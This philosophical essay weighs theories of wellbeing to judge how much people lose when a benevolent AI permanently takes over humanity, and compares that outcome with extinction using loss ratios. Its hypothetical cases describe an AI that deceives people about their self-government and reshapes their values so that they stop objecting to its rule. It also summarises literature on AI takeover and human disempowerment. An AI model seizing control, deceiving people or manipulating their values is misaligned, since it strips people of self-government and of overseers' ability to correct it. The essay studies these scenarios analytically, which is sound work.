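Tiberius thinks almost everyone values health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work. The AI can provide health and leave people free to enjoy happiness, friendship and family, but it threatens meaningful work. Raibley told the University of Kansas that the activities that psychologists have found to be rewarding in themselves include family life, gardening, sport, art, learning, playing an instrument and volunteering. People could fairly easily keep doing all of these except volunteering. This suggests that most people are closer to Teresa than to Viktor,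 but the evidence is weak because people may not notice how much they value having a say until they lose it.

### Can Viktor learn to want less?

Viktor could reduce his loss by changing his values. Tiberius describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment but has no talent for the novels she keeps writing. Jane could keep both values and pursue them in another art. Viktor could invent puzzles for his grandchildren, or serve his neighbours by visiting the lonely. He could also change what he counts as success. Tiberius says in the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor* that people's standards of success for their values can shift over time.

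These changes have limits. Nothing Viktor can do under the AI amounts to governing, so he would have to stop valuing it or accept that he has failed at it. He is also old to be starting again. Tiberius notes that someone who has practised law for twenty years can't expect as much fulfilment from switching to medicine as a student choosing between the two can.

People often adjust to serious losses. A dancer who can no longer walk after an accident may grieve for a year and then find that she loves teaching. Raibley's requirement that values respond to evidence explains why this change is sensible, since she would be worse off if she spent her life preparing for auditions. Most of us would say both that she now has a good life and that she lost something in the accident. If Viktor adjusts as she did, the same is true of him.

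Viktor's case differs from the dancer's because the AI caused his loss. That makes the loss an injustice, but it may not make his new life any worse for him. If an attacker had injured the dancer, she could still come to love teaching for the same good reasons.

In the reshaped variant, the AI changes people's values directly. The dancer learned something about her body and then about what she enjoyed, but reshaped Ana learned nothing that would give her a reason to stop caring about humanity's future. Her values didn't respond to evidence, so she falls short of Raibley's model. How far short is hard to say, because responsiveness is only one feature of the model and Raibley doesn't give the features exact weights. If she spends the next fifty years successfully pursuing the values she has left, she may still resemble the model quite closely.

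The case is harder for Tiberius, who doesn't require a person's values to be authentic. If the AI only removed Ana's concern for public life, her score would fall from 60 to 58, because she would lose the 2 points she still got from it. But if she came to care more about her family instead, raising its importance to 7, her score would rise to 76, above the 74 she would have had if humans ruled. Tiberius could object that the new values don't suit Ana emotionally, but the AI might choose values that do.

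Raibley argues that theories like his don't give people an easy way to raise their wellbeing, because people find it much harder to change what they really care about than to lower their standards or pick up an easy desire. To remove a value completely, the AI would have to change Ana's feelings, plans and judgments together. If it changed only her judgment, she might still feel sad whenever she passed the council building. But this is only a practical difficulty, and an AI that does every task better than people can would presumably overcome it.

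Tiberius does limit when one person should override another's values for her own good. The values must be truly harmful to her, and she must be able to change. The helper must also know enough about the situation and have the right relationship with her, which depends partly on trust and intimacy. The AI may know Ana better than anyone, but it benefits if she stops objecting to its rule, so she has good reason to distrust its motives. Her hope for humanity makes her sad, but it is hardly as harmful as Tiberius's examples of drug addiction and abusive relationships. However, these conditions are meant to guide helpers who can't be sure what is best, so they don't show that Ana would be worse off if the AI ignored them and happened to be right.

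### Being satisfied with one's life

The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) explains both conditions. If a woman's partner is secretly unfaithful and she would be dissatisfied if she knew, her satisfaction is not informed. Satisfaction is autonomous if she formed it in the normal way, without anyone manipulating her.

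On Sumner's theory, deceived Ana fails the information condition if the truth about her council would make her dissatisfied. A neighbour who was told the same lie but would stay satisfied after learning the truth passes, so the lie makes only Ana's satisfaction unreliable. Reshaped Ana fails the autonomy condition, at least where her satisfaction depends on no longer caring who rules.

It is less clear how badly off this leaves her. If a score of 9 out of 10 is too high, the right score could still be 7 or 2. We could score her by how satisfied she would be if the AI had left her alone, but then she would get the same score as informed Ana without feeling any of informed Ana's regret. And if the AI tricked her into believing that her daughter hated her, her misery would surely be bad for her, even though it would be neither informed nor autonomous.

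Plant argues that life-satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory. He imagines someone whose only desires about his life as a whole are to run a marathon and to fall in love. Plant says this person's satisfaction with his life is just how far he has satisfied those desires. This is the same as Parfit's global theory. If Plant is right, asking Ana how satisfied she is with her life adds nothing to asking which whole life she would prefer.

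One could reply that people are often satisfied with less than they want. Ana might say that her life is fine compared with how most people in history have lived, and still want humans to govern themselves. The philosopher Daniel Haybron similarly argues that satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, not how good it is. Plant answers that theorists can ask people how well their lives are going instead of how satisfied they are. That avoids the objection, but people living under the AI could still score high on an ordinary satisfaction survey even if they all wanted something much better.

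Plant mainly objects that people could give themselves perfect lives just by deciding that their lives are perfect. He calls this automaximisation, and thinks Sumner's two conditions don't prevent it. Informed Ana could know all the facts, suffer no manipulation and still decide to rate her life 10 out of 10. The theories of Tiberius and Raibley are less vulnerable to this objection, because deciding that she governs her town wouldn't make it true.

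### Claudia's feelings

Self-fulfilment, which includes fulfilling one's emotional nature, is central to Haybron's view of wellbeing. Raibley quotes Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who values wealth and status more than happiness. She has plenty of both, doesn't regret her choice and isn't mistaken about any facts. But her work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed, and she could have been happy as a teacher or a painter.

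Reshaped Ana may be in the same position. If arguing about drains used to energize her, and the AI changed her values but not her temperament, she might sincerely approve of a life that leaves her emotionally flat. Her emotions would then reveal a problem that her values didn't. Raibley would judge her life similarly, because he thinks conflict between a person's values and her emotions is bad for her in itself.

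The deceived variant is more awkward for this kind of theory. Ana's council meetings still engage her, so her emotional nature may be very well fulfilled. Someone who thinks the lie harms her would have to say that self-fulfilment requires more than the right feelings, or that it is only part of wellbeing.

A review of Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses depression to argue that emotional fulfilment may matter apart from values. A severely depressed person may value nothing. Tiberius then struggles to explain why her life goes badly, because she has no values that could go unfulfilled, but her need to care about something is clearly unmet. The same would be true of people whom an AI had left with no values.

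### People born under the AI

Ana's daughter cares about her friends, dancing and an old dialect she is learning, and the AI prevents none of this. She doesn't value self-government. She has also given up nothing, so the comparison with the injured dancer doesn't fit her, and she is more like someone born in a place where nobody dances.

If the best life for a person is the best she can have in her environment, and the AI is part of that environment, the daughter's life may not fall short. We could compare her life with the one she would have led among self-governing people, but she would have had different values there. Tiberius doesn't think value fulfilment comes in units small enough for fine comparisons. She says that even for one person, several quite different lives may be about equally good. Tiberius could therefore say that the daughter would have been a happy mayor in one world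 and is a happy dancer in this one, and that neither life is clearly better.

Tiberius has a better argument about some of the other people born under the AI. In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2023) summarises Tiberius's view that appropriate values are "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person". A child with Viktor's temperament might grow up restless and bored by every pastime, without knowing what was missing. Public life would have suited him, so he has lost something even though he has never valued it. Haybron could say the same. But only people whose temperaments don't fit the AI's world suffer this loss, and Ana's daughter may not be one of them.

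Raibley's model of a well-functioning agent is the same for everyone, so we might be able to use it to identify a wider loss. If the AI removes every difficulty, people may grow up with few serious projects and little practice in carrying them out, and they would be further from the model than their grandparents were. The daughter could avoid this by working hard at her dialect, because Raibley asks whether she realises her values and doesn't require those values to include politics.

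Sumner would ask how she came to be satisfied with her life. Every child absorbs values from other people, so her satisfaction can be autonomous even though her upbringing shaped it. If she has read about self-government, talked to her mother about it and still prefers dancing, her endorsement looks as genuine as most people's. Her endorsement would be more doubtful if the AI ran the schools and taught children that humans had always governed badly. But after a few generations that schooling would be normal, and Sumner would need a standard of normality that didn't change with it.

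According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius accepts a similar result about a slave who has come to value his life. Criticism of his values has to start from other things he values, so under certain conditions his life could go well for him. Such criticism is often possible, since most slaves value something that slavery denies them. It might be possible for Ana's daughter too, if she hates it when her friends make plans without asking her. But if she doesn't mind that either, and the AI's world suits her temperament, Tiberius has no grounds for saying that she is badly off.

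## How close to extinction does each theory place this life?

Ana's daughter may have lost nothing according to Tiberius's theory, while a strict perfectionist would say she has lost nearly everything. To compare the AI's rule with human extinction on either view, we also need to know how many lives extinction would prevent and how good those lives would be.

### Catastrophes that people survive

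Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and has never limited it to extinction. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his later definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord similarly counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes in *The precipice* (2020): a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is permanently stuck in a terrible form.

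Ord counts some futures with survivors as existential catastrophes because humanity could become much better than it is now. He compares such a future to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering, but the parents may have ruled out most of the life she could have had. If our potential greatly exceeds our present condition, locking in that condition forever would be an existential catastrophe, although nobody's life would get worse.

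People in such a world might even like it. Ord allows for a "desired dystopia", such as a world where people never recognise some serious injustice, and the reshaped variant could be another.

Not every permanent loss is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that very little of our potential must remain. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition and put smaller permanent losses, which could still matter a great deal, in another category. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers definitions on which an event is an existential catastrophe if the loss it causes exceeds a large fraction of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She suggests 90% for the fraction and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

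Greaves also asks when such a catastrophe happens. In one of her examples, AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. She is inclined to think that the catastrophe is the takeover, and that learning the truth later would only be evidence of it. Similarly, if deceived Ana's world has suffered a catastrophe, it happened when the AI took over, whether or not she ever finds out.

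### Gambling with extinction

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, and give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Another future is worth less than 0.5 if a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting that other future for certain.

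Suppose humanity could either accept the AI's rule or press a button that gives a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the two options are equally good values the AI's rule at 0.6, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Someone who would press the button even if extinction were the more likely outcome values the AI's rule at less than 0.5.

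Many people would refuse to press the button at almost any odds. They may think Ana's life is very good, dislike risk, or think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. If two people agree about how well Ana is doing, the more cautious one will give the AI's rule a higher value, so the measure depends partly on attitudes to risk. A score of 60 out of 100 for Ana's life therefore doesn't have to mean a value of 0.6, but the calculations below assume for simplicity that it does.

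Moorhouse and MacAskill think a future could lose most of its value because people act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. The main theories lead to similar advice today, but a civilisation that can design new kinds of beings would have to choose between them. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. That future loses almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true, whereas if hedonism is true, rich lives of achievement and understanding waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

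Self-governing people could make either mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such people might engineer their own preferences to be satisfied with mediocre lives. But they would have some chance of changing their minds. Ana's neighbours can't correct the AI if it has chosen the wrong theory, so even a hedonist has a reason to worry about losing collective control.

### The loss ratio

The loss ratio compares what the test case loses with what extinction loses. If B is the value of the best feasible future, S the value of the test case and E the value of extinction, then

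L = (B − S) / (B − E).

A ratio of 0 means that nothing is lost, a ratio of 1 means that the test case is as bad as extinction, and a ratio above 1 means that it is worse. The ratio is also the highest risk of extinction worth taking for a chance at the best future instead of accepting the AI's rule. If the ratio is 0.6, accepting the AI's rule is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of the best future.

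Greaves points out that a measure built from differences doesn't need a privileged zero. Adding 1,000 to B, S and E would leave L unchanged. We do need to know how far extinction lies below the other two, though, and this is where the neutral level comes in. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a future with no people in it has the same value as a future full of lives at the neutral level. We can set both at zero. If the test case and the best future also have the same number of people, the number cancels out, and

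L = 1 − s/b,

where s is the wellbeing of a typical person under the AI and b is her wellbeing in the best feasible future. As before, people still govern themselves in that future. The table applies this formula to informed Ana, using invented scores.

| Theory | s | b | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, if both lives are equally pleasant | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Desire theory, counting only satisfied desires | 28 | 46 | 0.39 |
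| An objective list that gives her a low score | 40 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Desire theory, subtracting frustrated desires | 10 | 46 | 0.78 |
| Strict perfectionism | 10 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Any theory that puts her below the neutral level | −5 | 100 | 1.05 |

With a threshold of 50%, the AI's rule counts as an existential catastrophe in the last four rows. With a threshold of 90%, it counts as one only if Ana's life is below the neutral level, because the figure for strict perfectionism equals the threshold but does not exceed it.

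The order of the rows could change, because people who hold the same theory can score Ana differently. A hedonist who thinks self-government would have brought her 200 units of pleasure a year, instead of the 60 she gets under the AI, arrives at a ratio of 0.7. If it would have brought her only 50, the ratio is minus 0.2 and she is better off under the AI. Adding up Hurka's five goods gave Ana 60 points, for a ratio of 0.4. A list theorist who scores her at 40 must give more weight to what she lacks, perhaps by adding autonomy to the list. A perfectionist who also values her love, music and swimming might give her between 66 and 84 points, for a ratio between 0.34 and 0.16. A perfectionist reaches 0.9 only by treating nearly everything she still does as worthless. Hedonists can therefore disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with perfectionists.

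Desire theorists get ratios of 0.39 and 0.78 if they assume that the best future would satisfy all of Ana's desires, including her desire for work that people need. If machines would make her bridges unnecessary even in that future, the ratios fall to 0.28 and 0.69. But if what Ana wants for her daughter is to have other people depend on her, Ana's net score is minus 10 and the ratio is 1.22.

The AI can also lower the ratio without giving Ana anything she originally wanted. If it removes her three frustrated desires, the ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.39. If it replaces them with equally strong desires for puzzles and pageants, the ratio falls to 0. On Heathwood's version of the theory, where only her beliefs about her desires matter, deceiving her reduces the ratio to 0.28. But if we include her desire not to be deceived and count frustrated desires against her, deceiving her raises the ratio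 from 0.72 to 0.88.

For value-fulfilment theorists, the answer depends on what a person cares about. The ratio is 0.07 for Teresa, who cares most about family and prayer, and 0.61 for Viktor, who cares most about inventing and public life. If eight people in ten are like Teresa, one is like Ana and one is like Viktor, the ratio for the group is 0.12. If eight in ten are like Viktor and the others are like Teresa and Ana, it is 0.48.

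Viktor's case also shows how the ratio can mislead. If his failures count against him, he scores minus 56 under the AI and only 12 under human rule, which gives a ratio of 5.7. The ratio is this high in large part because he would lose only 12 points through extinction.

Capability theorists can't calculate a ratio until someone adds a neutral level. In the earlier example with health and political control, a neutral level of 0 gives Ana a ratio of 0.03 if control has a weight of one fifth and 0.29 if it has a weight of one half. For the same life, a neutral level of 4 gives ratios of 0.06 and 0.67.

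### If one missing good spoils the rest

These scores add up the good things in Ana's life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the total value low. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03.

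They draw a parallel with individual lives. Someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the people who are doing best.

Adding up Ana's scores for Hurka's five goods gave a ratio of 0.4. If we multiply them as fractions instead (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8), her life is worth less than 5% of the best one, and the ratio is 0.95. Switching from adding to multiplying matters more than most of the disagreements between theories.

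But multiplication is hard to believe for a single life. It implies that a person who has achieved nothing has no wellbeing, however happy and loved she is. Chronic pain is weak support for it too, because pain is bad in itself and also stops people from enjoying other things, whereas Ana's lack of achievement doesn't stop her from enjoying her friends. Multiplication may be more plausible for a whole civilisation, where one mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could affect nearly everyone.

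### How many people there are

So far the test case and the best future have had equal populations. If the AI allows humanity only a fraction f of the population it could have had,

L = 1 − f × s/b.

The table uses the same ratios of s to b as before, but the life below the neutral level is now at minus 10 out of 100.

| Theory | Equal populations | A tenth of the people | A thousandth of the people |
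|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, equally pleasant lives | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Desire theory, satisfied desires only | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.9994 |
| Objective list, 40 out of 100 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |
| Strict perfectionism, 10 out of 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Below the neutral level | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.0001 |

Hedonists and strict perfectionists disagree about almost everything when the populations are equal. But if the AI allows only a thousandth as many people, both judge the outcome to be nearly as bad as extinction, and their estimates differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

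Humanity's share of resources may be far smaller than a thousandth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, argues that humanity is likely to survive in excellent conditions on a tiny share of the resources it could have had. Once AIs are strong enough, people would be neither dangerous nor useful to them. Humans treat factory-farmed animals badly because they extract something of value from them, but superintelligent AIs would have nothing to extract from us. They would also find it easy to keep people healthy and happy, since that takes only a little of what people receive. But the AIs can't use the matter and energy of any star that goes to humans, so AIs that cared about us slightly would provide medicine freely and give us little of the universe.

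The post estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, while Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion. If humanity kept a whole galaxy, f would be at most one in 4 billion. No galaxies are mentioned in the test case, and people confined to Earth could have everything it includes.

A small share of resources could also reduce s. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, people with few resources couldn't grow into minds as powerful as the AIs that rule them, and in the very distant future a shortage of energy would limit how long they could live. A hedonist who thinks larger minds could feel far greater pleasure would then no longer judge the two lives equally pleasant.

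One reader of the post doubts that this arrangement would last, because AIs that cared slightly less about humans would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share power with them. That objection affects how likely the outcome is but doesn't change the ratio if it occurs.

### What scale has to do with control

A small population would produce a loss ratio close to 1 even if humans were in charge, so a ratio that high doesn't by itself show that losing control is terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Its science advances, and it has replaced war with bargaining. In an illustrative table, they give it a value of 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with the resources people use, which makes its loss ratio 0.9999. The value is so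 low because these people live in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies.

The lives in the best future may not even be better than Ana's. The total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, might favour using a fixed amount of resources to support enormous numbers of people with only moderate wellbeing. Suppose the best future has a thousand times as many people as the test case, with 20 points each, while Ana and her neighbours have 60. The ratio is 1 − (1/1,000) × (60/20), or 0.997. On the total view, the AI's rule is then almost as bad as extinction, although everyone under it has three times the wellbeing of people in the best future.

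Control still matters here because self-governing people who stay in one solar system can change their minds and expand later, while Ana's descendants would need the AI's permission. But this makes control valuable as a means of creating more people, not as a good that Ana has lost.

The AI may also have welfare of its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Ord takes "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans create, and Greaves thinks a takeover by sentient, intelligent beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If the AIs' lives in those distant galaxies add up to half the value of the best future, the ratio is about 0.5 even if humans keep almost nothing. Keeping Ana and her neighbours alive then hardly changes the total.

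### Counting only people who are alive now

Some people care about making existing people's lives go well and see no value in adding more people. If we count only the people alive when the AI takes over, f is 1, because the same people exist in the best future and in the test case. The ratio is then 1 − s/b again, and the choice of wellbeing theory matters as much as it did before we considered scale.

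Both s and b now refer only to the years these people have left, because nothing can take away the good years they have already had. For Ana, extinction means dying today instead of living for centuries, either under the AI or among people who govern themselves. If life under the AI gives her 60 points for every 100 she would have had among people who govern themselves, the ratio is 0.4, and the number of galaxies that stay empty doesn't change it.

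Extinction is also a much smaller loss on this view, since the loss doesn't include anybody who would have been born later. Greaves warns that defining catastrophes by comparison with extinction picks out very bad outcomes only if extinction itself is enormously bad. If only present people count, a ratio of 0.9 means a loss of nine tenths of what they would lose in extinction, which is far smaller than the astronomical loss the same ratio represents on the total view.

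### If value has a ceiling

Many people find it absurd to value the common-sense utopia so little. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. One way to avoid this is to say that value has an upper limit. In the same illustrative table, they give the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on such views, so its loss ratio is 0.2.

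One such formula is n/(n + 25), where n is the number of best possible lives, in billions. A life that scores 40 out of 100 counts as 0.4 of such a life. Suppose the AI rules a hundred billion people. A hedonist who thinks their lives are as good as possible gets 100/125, or 0.8. A list theorist who scores them at 40 gets 40/65, or 0.62, and a strict perfectionist who scores them at 10 gets 10/35, or 0.29. The ratios are 0.2, 0.38 and 0.71, so they differ again, though less than when the populations were equal.

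This works only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution. The limit could instead apply to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity would then add so little that each extra galaxy would be worth almost exactly as much as the last, and the ratio would return to nearly 1.

The ratio also depends on whether we subtract bad lives from good ones before or after applying the limit. Suppose 90 billion people under the AI have the best possible lives and 10 billion have lives at minus 50. Subtracting first leaves the equivalent of 85 billion of the best lives, which gives a ratio of 0.23. Applying the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtracting gives 0.38. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, but it implies that even a tiny share of misery can prevent a vast civilisation from being worth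 half of what it could be. A theorist who uses it should care less about how Ana is doing than about whether the AI's world contains people who would be better off not existing.

### Lives that are good, but not good enough

On critical-level views, adding a person makes the world better only if her wellbeing exceeds some positive level. Adding someone below that level makes the world worse, even if her life is well worth living for her. Philosophers adopt such views partly to avoid the conclusion that an enormous population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

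If the critical level is c, each life contributes its wellbeing minus c, and

L = 1 − f × (s − c)/(b − c).

Suppose lives under the AI score 40, lives in the best future score 100, and the critical level is 50. With equal populations, each life under the AI contributes minus 10 and each life in the best future contributes 50. The loss under the AI is therefore 60 per life, compared with 50 for extinction, so L is 1.2 and extinction would be better. If lives under the AI scored 60, L would be 0.8. A critical level therefore makes the theory of wellbeing more important, because a modest change in Ana's score determines whether the AI's rule is better or worse than extinction.

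The figure of 1.2 applies to people who aren't born yet. Ana exists in all three outcomes, so the critical level is subtracted from her wellbeing in each and cancels out. Her own ratio is still 0.6 if her score is 40, so killing her wouldn't benefit her. A critical-level theorist could say that the AI should look after Ana and her neighbours for the rest of their lives, but that it would be better if they had no descendants.

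### An economic model without control

Economists also compare AI takeover with extinction, and their results depend on what they take to be good for people. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cares about human welfare should accept in exchange for the wealth that advanced AI could bring. A person's wellbeing at any time depends only on her consumption, C:

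u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

The number θ (theta) measures aversion to risk, and the higher it is, the less extra wealth adds to wellbeing. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which grows without limit. If θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1. Death has a value of zero.

The formula has no term for who makes the decisions. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge, because slow human decisions hold the economy back, and by 5% to 40% a year if AI takes over. The takeover is irreversible, and people can't interfere with what the AI does. If the AI's goals match human flourishing and stay that way, the planner always prefers the takeover. This outcome, which they call "cornucopia", is very close to the test case and has a loss ratio of 0 in this model.

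Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and Prettner do mention loss of agency and purpose as a threat to human minds that could gradually increase the risk of extinction, although in their equation this risk rises with consumption. They also count permanent disempowerment as "doom", along with extinction, and give doom a value of zero in their calculations. So humans who have permanently lost control can have a loss ratio of 0 or 1, depending on whether the AI's goals suit them.

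Their results also show how heavily the planner would have to weigh control to choose differently. With growth of 30% a year under AI and future wellbeing discounted by 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction to reach cornucopia if θ is 1, but only about a 1 in 100,000 risk if θ is 2. These risks are the loss ratios for a world where humans stay in charge, measured from cornucopia. If θ is 2, which the paper treats as realistic, people who keep control have almost as much wellbeing as people can have, because further wealth hardly improves their lives.

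With θ at 2, the planner would reject even a perfectly safe takeover if losing control made everyone's life 0.01% worse. With θ at 1, the planner would reject it only if losing control made lives more than 45% worse. A hedonist who thinks people would be just as happy under the AI can leave control out of the formula, but Ana's desire for a say in her town would be enough to reverse the result when θ is 2.

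## What follows if the theories are combined, or if we are unsure which is true?

The theories of wellbeing differ sharply on how much Ana has lost. A philosopher who finds some truth in several theories could combine them. Someone who thinks only one is true, but doesn't know which, could instead weight each theory's estimate of Ana's loss by how likely they think the theory is to be true.

### Enjoying what is good

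Hedonists have trouble explaining what is wrong with a life of trivial pleasures, and list theorists have trouble explaining what is wrong with a life full of worthwhile things that the person doesn't care about. Parfit's suggestion that people need both worthwhile things and a strong desire for them avoids both problems. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, defends a similar view, on which a person is well off only if her life contains objective goods and she enjoys them. Philosophers call such theories hybrids.

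The person has to take pleasure in the good thing itself. As Hurka (2019) points out in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, someone who eats chocolate while reading a poem that gives him no pleasure isn't enjoying poetry. So an AI couldn't make Ana better off in this way by playing her physics lectures while it stimulated her brain to give her pleasure.

A great deal depends on how enjoyment and worth combine. Suppose an evening on the council gave Ana 5 points of enjoyment, since much of it concerned drains, and had 8 points of objective worth. The AI replaces it with a pageant that gives her 12 points of enjoyment but has only 1 point of worth. (The figures are invented, with *e* for enjoyment and *g* for worth.)

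| How they combine | Council | Pageant | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added: e + g | 13 | 13 | None |
| Added, with a bonus for enjoying what is good: e + g + eg/10 | 17 | 14.2 | 16% |
| Multiplied: e × g | 40 | 12 | 70% |

If the two add up, the extra pleasure makes up for everything Ana has lost. Hurka notes that on such a theory a life of mindless pleasure could be ideal if the pleasure were intense enough. He suggests that a good might count for more when a person has had little of it, so a little achievement would benefit a comfortable but idle person more than a lot more comfort would. Pageants could then still make up for what Ana has lost, but less easily.

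Multiplying makes pleasure in trivial things worth much less, but enough pleasure can still make up for an activity's low worth. A pageant that gave Ana 50 points of enjoyment would score 50 and beat the council. To prevent this, a theorist would have to say that pageants have no worth, or that an activity is only as good as the lower of its two scores. Under the second rule, the pageant scores 1 however much Ana enjoys it, and the council scores 5.

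Multiplying is more plausible here than for Hurka's five goods, where Ana's low score for achievement lowered the value of her friendships. A hybrid theorist multiplies within each activity, so her friendships keep their full value as long as she enjoys them.

Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* discusses an objection to any theory on which neither enjoyment nor worth counts for anything without the other. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines Ajay, who already has some success in worthwhile projects and then discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. Surely his life is now slightly better. Kagan replies that sensory pleasure might always be enjoyment of something good, namely one's own body. If so, Ana's warm baths count after all, but other idle pleasures, such as counting grains of sand, still don't.

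The same objection applies to worthwhile things that a person doesn't enjoy. Hurka imagines Tiger Woods playing superb golf only for the money, with plenty of pleasure elsewhere in his life. It is hard to accept that this life is no better than one in which he earns the same money by counting blades of grass.

These examples support the middle row of the table, where enjoyment and worth each count separately but count for more together. But even a moderate hybrid can have awkward implications. In an example from Heathwood, you want to reward a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy a Miles Davis concert. If Davis's music is much worthier of enjoyment, some hybrids imply that the Davis concert would be better for her. An AI that acted on such a theory might choose activities for Ana that she would enjoy much less than the alternatives, because it judged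 them worthier.

Hybrid theorists also disagree about the deceived variant. For those who think the good a person enjoys has to exist, Ana's pleasure in governing her town counts for little, because she doesn't govern it. But Hurka thinks Aristotle's pleasure in his false physics was significantly good, because knowledge is a fitting thing to be pleased about, even though Aristotle only thought he had it. Ana's pride in her council could be good for the same reason.

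Hurka's account also supports informed Ana's regret. If pleasure is a fitting response to something good, pain is a fitting response to something bad, such as one's failure in an important project. He thinks such a response can also have value, though the pain itself is still bad. If so, by stopping Ana from minding, the AI would take away something of value as well as some pain.

Hurka doubts that the combination needs a value of its own. It may be enough to add the worth of an activity to the value of responding to it fittingly. A hybrid theory therefore doesn't settle the dispute about Ana, because its defenders still have to decide how far pleasure can replace other goods.

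### What philosophers and other people think

Expert opinion might help us find out which theory is most probable. In 2020 the philosophy database PhilPapers surveyed academic philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,642 of them answered a question about whether they would enter the experience machine. Of these, 76.86% accepted or leaned towards "no", 13.34% accepted or leaned towards "yes", and 9.81% gave another answer.

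That counts against hedonism, but it doesn't support any particular rival, because desire theorists, list theorists and most hybrid theorists can all refuse the machine. Philosophers were also evenly divided on the related question of whether the meaning of life is subjective (about 33%) or objective (about 32%), while about 16% thought there was none.

The question about the machine was about what people would do, not what would be good for them. The survey covered only philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it. Many respondents probably learned about Nozick's machine as students, in a lecture on why hedonism is false, so their answers are hardly independent.

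Studies of people without philosophical training have mixed results. Haybron told people about a man who believes his life is going well when in fact it is going catastrophically. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* reports that they called the man happy but denied that he had wellbeing. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron describes his early surveys as informal and in need of larger samples. The result also seems to conflict with Kneer and Haybron's later finding that judgments about who is "doing well" depend far more on a person's inner state than on her circumstances. The two results are compatible if most people give circumstances a little weight, enough for a catastrophe to change their judgment.

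Immoral people are another test, because someone can enjoy a wicked life. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) gave participants stories about wrongdoing against outsiders that the wrongdoer's own society approved of. For a large majority, bad character greatly reduced their willingness to say the person had a good life, but had no effect on whether they called the person happy. In a journal article on the subject, Kneer and Haybron conclude that morality doesn't play a fundamental role in how ordinary people think about wellbeing either. The meaning of "happy" is also disputed. Phillips and colleagues, in a 2011 study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness*, used survey data to argue that the ordinary concept mixes psychology with evaluation.

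A survey of the public about Ana would need careful wording. People might deny that she has "a good life" because they think she ought to resist the AI, and still think that she is doing very well. Even if everyone understood the question the same way, a popular view about wellbeing could be false. Defenders of an unpopular theory need to explain why so many people disagree with them, but hedonists already explain this by saying that valuing reality and control is a useful habit.

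### An average over theories

Without an answer from surveys, a person has to rely on her own judgment of the arguments. Suppose she gives hedonism a probability of 0.2, desire theory 0.2 and an objective list 0.6. With equal populations, the earlier loss ratios for informed Ana were 0 for equally pleasant lives, 0.39 counting only satisfied desires and 0.6 on the stricter list. The expected loss ratio is then

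0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.438,

or about 0.44.

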